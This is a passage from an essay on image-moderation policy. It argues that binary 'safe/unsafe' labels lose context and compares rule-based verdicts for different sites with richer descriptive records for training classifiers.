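| Homework site for young children | No nudity | Block |
| Stock-photo library | Nudity needs a signed release | Hold until someone finds the release |
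| Generator asked for a breast-examination leaflet | Nudity only if the request calls for it | Full reward |
| Generator asked for a woman reading in a garden | Nudity only if the request calls for it | No reward |

The label "unsafe" is wrong for the charity and the generator making a leaflet, and "safe" is wrong for the homework site and the generator asked for a garden. The library can't use either label because it needs a document. If the charity later decides to avoid nudity on its front page, it can change one rule without asking anyone to relabel its pictures.

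This works only if the record is right, and a mistake about the setting would affect everyone whose rule depends on the setting. People may agree more easily about what a picture contains than about whether it is harmful, as the raters in *Jury Duty* did. Song and colleagues had three models answer factual questions about 8,973 pictures, and all three agreed on 97.5% of the answers. That figure overstates how well they agree on hard questions, because there were about 53 questions per picture and most were probably as easy as whether a family portrait contains cannabis. Someone who wants to post pornography could also make the record wrong by adding a stethoscope and a few lines of medical text.

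### The case for one bit

A site eventually has to either publish the leaflet or not, and the library's "hold" only keeps it off the site for now. A moderator given a long description with no verdict would have more to read and would still have to decide.

Simple rules are also harder to argue around. The person with the stethoscope can't get around a ban on all nudity, but anyone can try to claim an exception for medicine. It is also easier to check whether a simple rule has worked. The Australian officials could count matching ratings at a glance, but had to discuss whether "blood and gore" belonged in the advice. A ban on all nudity does stop the charity from showing its leaflet, but a site for young children might reasonably accept that.

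For some material, a richer label adds almost nothing to the decision. Sexual pictures of real children are the clearest case, since the reasoning in *Ferber* doesn't depend on the audience or the caption. Flexibility can even be dangerous here, because LlavaGuard's design lets a customer permit a whole category, and no customer should be able to permit child abuse material. A service could keep the rules against such material outside the policy that customers edit, and have them override it.

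These are good arguments for making the final verdict a single bit, but much weaker arguments for training a model on one. Someone with the leaflet's record can work out the verdict for the charity, the homework site or a site that doesn't exist yet, but can't reconstruct the record from "unsafe" alone. A classifier or generator trained on that label can't learn from it that the charity's case was different.

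A binary label loses more information by being separated from its question than by being only one bit. PolicyShiftGuard was also trained on yes-or-no answers, with the violated category named when the answer was yes, but each answer came with the policy it applied. The hard rewards in *RubricRL* worked well for counting objects, where the question was clear. Ten thousand binary labels for "does this show a bare breast?" would make a good training set, whereas labels for "is this harmful?" mix answers to many questions, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

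Somebody still has to choose the weights. CLEARD takes them from rules for each country. In jury learning, whoever picks the jury determines them, and in a policy-conditioned classifier, whoever writes the policy does. Han and Lee chose how much each detector counted in their harm score. The BBFC consulted the public before it changed how much a sex scene or a cannabis joint should count.
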